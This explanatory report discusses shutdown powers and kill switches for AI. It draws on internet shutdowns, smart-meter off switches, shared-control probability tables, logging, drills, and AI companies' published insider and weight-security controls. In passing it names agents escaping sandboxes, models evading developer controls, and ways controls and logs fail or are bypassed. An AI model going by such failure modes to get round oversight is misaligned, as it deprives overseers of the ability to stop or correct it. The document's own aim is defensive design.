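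Access Now, which campaigns against all internet shutdowns, includes blocks on single apps and outages caused by air strikes in its count. These differ from an official ordering a company to switch something off. Myanmar and India account for just over half the total. Internet Society (2026), which keeps a separate record, notes that deliberate disruptions are increasingly hard to tell apart from other outages. It ranks China first by days under a shutdown because of one very long case, although Access Now recorded only two shutdowns there in 2025. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warned in January 2026 that governments were increasingly cutting access during protests, elections and crises, according to Mishra (2026).

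### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike the internet, an AI agent can attack people by itself, so shutting one down may have a safety benefit that shutting down the internet during an exam does not. The record of internet shutdowns therefore shows how officials may abuse a shutdown power, but provides little evidence of how much good a power to shut down AI could do.

Internet and AI shutdowns also affect different people. An internet shutdown cuts off a population, including witnesses to police violence, and few of them can go to court in time. An AI shutdown would first affect a company with expensive lawyers, and its users could still phone one another or switch to a competing model. This difference will shrink if people come to rely on AI for news, medical advice and work, or if one order can stop all the major models.

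Governments usually cut off the internet within their own borders, but an American order to an AI company could affect users worldwide, as the June order did. Most of those users cannot vote in American elections. To shut off AI, a country that hosts no major AI company would have to block foreign models at its border, which would itself be a kind of internet shutdown.

Outsiders can detect many internet shutdowns by measuring traffic. They would also notice if a popular AI model disappeared, but they might not notice if officials had secretly made a company restrict one of the model's functions. Partial controls on AI could therefore be easier to hide than the shutdowns Access Now counts.

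### When safety logs become surveillance

Monitoring raises a separate problem, because someone can misuse the logs without shutting anything down. Eran Kahana of Stanford and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute both told Hall that better monitoring is essential for catching incidents early. But a log of what an AI agent did may also contain its user's emails, medical questions or political plans.

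Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies log how people use their systems and review the patterns alongside each user's role. This is reasonable, since someone preparing a coup might make many requests that each look innocent. For AI development, they suggest companies could even record activity on researchers' own computers. They acknowledge that a court could order a company to hand over such logs, but they mention this as a legal risk to the company rather than a threat to users' privacy.

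The same paper warns that cheap AI labour could help a government expand surveillance and enforce laws selectively against its opponents. Reading millions of conversations would once have required an impractical number of staff. An AI model can search them for signs of a planned attack, and a small change to its instructions could make it search for plans to organise a workers' strike.

Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of giving AI systems more personal data for the sake of safety, such as by letting a chatbot read a user's web search history to judge whether a request is malicious. They do want more monitoring of how people use AI and how it fails, but much of that could rely on incident reports and totals that do not identify anyone.

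How intrusive a log needs to be depends on its purpose. To catch an agent that escapes its sandbox, a company mainly needs to record the agent's commands and network connections, but to catch a person misusing AI, it has to examine what that person asks for. A log of commands and connections can contain less personal information, although it will inevitably include some if the agent is working on someone's files.

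Surveillance is also harder to notice and undo than a shutdown. Users know when a model stops working, and its owner can switch it back on, but users may never learn that someone has read their conversations, and whoever read them keeps the information. The thefts of wiretap data from phone companies and the warnings in "Keys Under Doormats" suggest that large stores of logs would attract foreign spies as well as the governments that could lawfully demand them.

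### Which disagreements are about facts

A rough formula helps to separate the disputes over facts from those over values. Let *p* be the chance in a given year that a shutdown power prevents a disaster, and *D* the harm that the disaster would do. Let *q* be the chance that someone abuses the power, and *A* the harm from that abuse. The power does more good than harm if

*p* × *D* > *q* × *A*.

Both *p* and *q* are questions of fact, though hard to answer. They depend on how often AI systems will escape control, whether companies would stop them without an order, whether a switch would work, and how officials would behave. Internet shutdowns provide some evidence about *q*, but *p* has no comparable record. ControlAI cites AI company leaders who put the chance of extinction at 10% to 25%, but *p* covers only the disasters that a shutdown would prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates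 are personal judgements with no solid basis, and note that they often differ by orders of magnitude.

The sizes of *D* and *A* depend partly on values. Someone who counts everyone who might live in the future will consider extinction so bad that even a tiny *p* justifies the power. Someone who puts more weight on political freedom may consider one shutdown before an election worse than years of modest accidents. Similarly, people who agree on how many attacks monitoring logs would prevent can still disagree about how much privacy to give up.

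Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a calculation can settle the matter. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Supporters of shutdown powers can respond that people who never agreed to the risks of advanced AI have a claim to protection too. In a poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted to pause its development. The fear is widespread, but that does not satisfy a principle meant to protect people who disagree with the majority.

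## Ways to protect a safety control from misuse

In 2010 Britain planned to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that energy companies could turn off remotely. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, warned that an attacker could use the same function to black out the country. One remedy they proposed was shared control, in which several keyholders must agree before the switch can be used. This can also protect many other kinds of off switch.

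### The off switch in the electricity meter

Energy companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who did not pay. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter normally took a court order and a visit to the house, but companies could change a smart meter's tariff remotely. *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post announcing the research on the Cambridge group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, questions whether the government should accept this argument.

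Anderson and Fuloria (2010), in *Who Controls the off Switch?*, pointed out that cutting off a country's electricity had previously required attacking power stations or the grid, which were increasingly well defended. With an off switch in every home's meter, an attacker could instead exploit the commands, software updates or cryptographic keys that control the meters. Anderson and Fuloria called a successful attack "the cyber equivalent of a nuclear strike", because almost everything else stops soon after the electricity does.

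Recovery could be very slow. *Smart meter security*, a later survey by Anderson and Fuloria, estimated that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house and repair or replace the meters. In the meantime, the government would probably have to let any competent electrician bypass a dead meter. Even a small fault can require many visits. In Soweto, customers discovered that their prepayment meters gave them the maximum credit when the voltage dropped, and the electricity company had to replace 55,000 meters.

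An insider could also cause a blackout. A critic quoted in ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk* said that a programmer at a metering company could add code to turn off every meter on a chosen date. The critic added that suddenly disconnecting so many homes could damage the grid.

Anderson and Fuloria wanted shared control and a local override in place before the national rollout of smart meters, according to The Register's *Smart meters pose hacker kill-switch risk, warn boffins* (2010). In *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett told the government that a centralised system would be much more vulnerable to unauthorised disconnections than a distributed one. Britain chose a centralised system anyway, in which the Data Communications Company (DCC) relays messages between energy suppliers and meters.

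### The arithmetic of shared control

Suppose that *n* people hold keys and *k* of them must agree. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker compromises a given keyholder, and *q* the chance that a given keyholder is unavailable in an emergency. If the keyholders are independent of one another, the chance of misuse is the chance that the attacker compromises at least *k* of them:

P(misuse) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *k* to *n*.

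C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of *n*. The control fails in an emergency if more than *n* − *k* keyholders are unavailable, since too few are then left to approve the stop:

P(failure to stop) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *q*ⁱ × (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*.

The table's values, *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1, are illustrative, because nobody knows the chance that an attacker will compromise a particular keyholder.

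| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance of failure to stop |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Any one of three | 0.0297 | 0.001 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.000001 | 0.271 |

Giving three people a key that each can use alone makes an emergency stop very reliable but nearly triples the risk of misuse. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates misuse, but the stop then fails more than a quarter of the time. Requiring any two of the three to agree makes both misuse and failure less likely than with a single key. Requiring three of five lowers both risks further, to about 0.00001 for misuse and 0.009 for failure, but the organisation then has to train five people and keep them reachable.

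The same formulas describe voting among sensors in an industrial safety system, where *p* is the chance that a sensor trips by mistake and *q* is the chance that it misses a real emergency. Unlike a sensor, a compromised keyholder can refuse a necessary stop as well as approve a harmful one, so requiring all three keyholders to approve a stop gives each of them a veto.

### Why the keys must be independent

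The low risk of misuse under the two-of-three rule depends on the attacker having to compromise each keyholder separately. Suppose there is also a 0.005 chance that a single event compromises every key, such as a break-in at the server that stores them. The chance of misuse becomes

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0053,

which is nearly 18 times as high as before. Requiring all three keys would barely help, because the risk would still be about 0.005. An organisation in this position would gain far more from moving the keys apart than from adding keyholders.

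Three keyholders may be less independent than they look. They might sign in through the same account system, use the same model of phone or report to a manager who can order all of them to approve. One keyholder might also be able to appoint another, a gap Microsoft addressed in its guidance after the Stryker attack. Keyholders can also become unavailable at the same time, for example during a phone outage.

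An organisation can also set different rules for different actions. For example, one person might be allowed to pause a system for an hour, while a longer shutdown would need approval from two people. This keeps the first response fast and limits the harm from one stolen key, although someone with that key could pause the system repeatedly unless the rules prevented it.

### Other safeguards

Shared control does not help if an attacker finds a way around the approval step, so it works best in combination with other protections.

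| Safeguard | Most useful against | Least useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on devices per command | Mass shutdown with a stolen key | Attack on one important device |
| Delay | Harmful command that someone can spot and cancel | Attack that nobody is watching for |
| Separate network | Outsider on the internet | Insider with access to that network |
| Local override | Malicious or mistaken shutdown | Operator who wants to ignore a valid stop |
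| Tamper-evident log | Insider who hides past actions | Attacker who does not mind discovery |
| Drill | Untrained staff and broken equipment | Secret theft of a key |
| Keep-alive signal | Attacker who blocks stop commands | Attacker who wants to cause a shutdown |

### Limits and delays on British smart meters

Britain's smart meter rules limit how many commands a company can send in a given period. The strictest rules apply to critical commands. For first-generation meters, Smart DCC's *SMETS1 Supporting Requirements* defines a critical instruction as one that could affect a home's energy supply or the security of its devices.

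Under Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures*, each energy supplier tells the DCC how many commands of each type it expects to send. If it gives no number for a type of critical command to second-generation meters, its limit for that type is zero. The DCC quarantines any commands above the limit, and the supplier must then send a digitally signed file listing which to release and which to delete. The DCC also sets limits of its own, so a supplier cannot remove all protection by asking for a very high number.

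A daily limit on disconnections can greatly slow an attack. If a supplier with five million meters could disconnect at most 1,000 a day, an attacker with full control of its systems would need almost 14 years to disconnect them all, and security staff would presumably notice before then.

An attacker might try to raise the limit first. The DCC therefore checks the signature on each request and rejects copies of old requests. If the new limits do not fit its guidance, it phones a senior person at the supplier, using contact details it already holds. It normally has up to 72 hours to process a change, or 24 hours for an urgent one. These are deadlines rather than minimum waiting times, so a malicious request could be processed before anyone has time to spot it.

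Limits also block legitimate work, because once a supplier exceeds its limit, the DCC holds back all further commands of the same type. An attacker could exploit this by using up the supplier's allowance. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *SECMP0008 Modification Report* (2017), the DCC originally reported held-back commands only by email. ScottishPower, a supplier, worried that its systems would treat the commands as lost and keep resending them, which could overload the network. Suppliers also needed more security-cleared staff to handle the emails outside office hours. Automatic alerts, which the current rules require, were estimated to cost the DCC £980,000.

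A limit like this suits a command that a company normally uses on a few customers at a time. It is harder to apply to an AI kill switch, which may have to stop thousands of copies of a model at once. A company could set a low limit for routine stops and require several keyholders to approve anything larger.

Deliberate delays have a similar drawback. Waiting a day before disconnecting a customer who has not paid does little harm, but an AI agent that is attacking other computers can do a lot of damage in a day. In some industrial systems even a few milliseconds matter. Anderson and Fuloria describe a proposed standard for electricity substations that would have required digital signatures on messages due within four milliseconds. Ordinary equipment at the time needed tens of milliseconds to produce and check a signature, and manufacturers said they could not comply. Anderson and Fuloria also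 questioned whether the signatures were needed, since anyone able to tap a substation's internal network could already operate the equipment by hand.

### Separate networks and local overrides

Many industrial controls once ran on closed networks, where designers saw little need to check who sent a command. Anderson and Fuloria explain that companies later moved these controls to internet technology because it was much cheaper. Anyone who could reach a device and knew its address could then operate it.

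The DCC uses a private, encrypted network that it designed with the intelligence agency GCHQ. Penny Brown, its chief operating officer, told a committee of the UK Parliament in June 2025 that an attacker was more likely to get in through employees than through a meter. A private network costs more to build and may not reach everyone. Brown said the DCC's network covered 99.5% of the country, and that the company was working on a way to connect the remaining homes through their own wi-fi. Those homes would depend partly on equipment the DCC does not control.

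Expensive security requirements can also lead companies to give up useful equipment. US regulators required utilities to protect their "critical assets", which included power stations that could restart without electricity from the grid. According to Anderson and Fuloria, some owners removed the diesel generators that made this possible, so that their stations would no longer count as critical. The grid then had fewer ways to recover from a blackout.

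A local override lets someone on site cancel a remote command. Anderson and Fuloria recommended one for home gateways, the devices that would let a household's appliances respond to electricity prices. If malware made millions of gateways switch off appliances, people could turn off their gateways and use the appliances normally until the manufacturer fixed the problem. An attack would then achieve little, so the gateways would be less attractive targets.

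An override on the electricity meter itself would be riskier, because a customer who had not paid could use it to restore the supply. The same problem is more serious with AI. A hospital could use an override to restart a model after a malicious shutdown, but a criminal could use the same override to keep a dangerous agent running. Giving the override to a second organisation, such as a regulator, would reduce this risk but slow recovery.

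### Logs and drills

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. Changing an old entry changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the organisation also needs to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint somewhere else. Such logs take up storage, may contain private information and are of little use if nobody reads them.

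Logs cannot reveal events that the system never recorded. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic accidentally left its filters for dangerous biological requests switched off for contractors who rated its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording which requests they would have flagged, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). During that time, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. An alarm that goes off when a log suddenly stops receiving entries might have caught the mistake much earlier.

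Drills are a good way to find out whether a control will work. Brown said that the DCC runs exercises with its staff based on recent cyberattacks. Drills also let an organisation measure *q* instead of guessing it. If it calls its three keyholders without warning 20 times and each fails to answer twice, *q* is about 0.1. Drills can't measure *p* as directly, because a keyholder whose key someone has secretly copied will respond normally.

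A drill that only tests whether people answer the phone may miss a broken switch, while one that stops the system interrupts useful work. Running the full test on a backup system is less disruptive, but the backup may not behave exactly like the live system.

### The cost of keep-alive signals

A keep-alive signal needs a reliable network because a lost connection triggers a shutdown. Anderson and Fuloria noted that many home internet connections were not reliable enough for constant remote control of important appliances.

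The DCC had 35 million meters on its network in June 2025. If each needed a regular signal to keep the electricity on and 1% lost contact, 350,000 meters would cut off the supply without any attack. A grace period would prevent many of these shutdowns, but a dangerous system could keep running during it.

Keep-alive signals work badly with shared control. If two of three people had to approve a new permission every day, and each was unavailable one day in ten, the system would shut down by mistake about ten times a year. A computer could issue the permissions automatically, but it would have to hold the keys itself, and an attacker who broke into it could keep the system running or shut it down.

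### What AI companies have published about their own controls

AI companies' published security measures concentrate on protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and lists weight security as a shared element.

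In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models. *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its systems, which, like the cap on meter commands, slows down even a thief who has a valid key.

These protections cover only some insiders. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Sophisticated insiders were still excluded in August 2026, according to rud.is. Anthropic said that no leading AI developer could yet protect its weights against such insiders or the most capable state hackers.

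Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that AI companies across the industry protect themselves against all insiders, including the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This would matter for kill switches and monitors too, since a chief executive could otherwise order staff to disable them.

Less sophisticated insiders can also get past controls. In 2026 a few contractors used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they obtained no model weights and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic found out only from an outside tip.

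OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes similar measures. Several people must approve access to unreleased weights, and the company screens its staff and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. Companies adopt such measures partly because of outside pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI asks companies that sign it to guard against insider threats.

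OpenAI's framework does not explain how the company protects its shutdown mechanism. It mentions shutdown only as an ability people might lose, for example because a model evades its developer's controls. It doesn't discuss people misusing the switch, and it doesn't specify who can order a stop, how staff should verify the order or how often they test the process. The ten controls that rud.is lists from Anthropic's August report are meant to protect model weights, but some of them, such as making privileged users sign in again every hour, could also make a shutdown mechanism safer.

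A kill switch needs different approval rules from those for access to model weights. An engineer who needs the weights can usually wait until the next day, but a company that needs to stop a dangerous agent can't. If two specific people must both approve a request and each is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the request fails 19% of the time. Requiring approval from any two of three people would reduce the failure rate to 2.8%, and letting any one of the three order a brief pause would reduce it to 0.1%.

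The companies may have good protections that they do not publish, since a detailed description could help an attacker. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls. OpenAI's rules may also change. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its safety framework and tightening permissions and network access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

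Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge these protections. Brundage et al. (2026) argue that outsiders cannot reliably check leading developers' safety and security claims. A company with a kill switch could publish how many people must approve a shutdown and how its last drill went, without naming the keyholders. An independent auditor could then run a surprise drill to check those claims. California's proposed "verified" shutdown plans might eventually require such drills.
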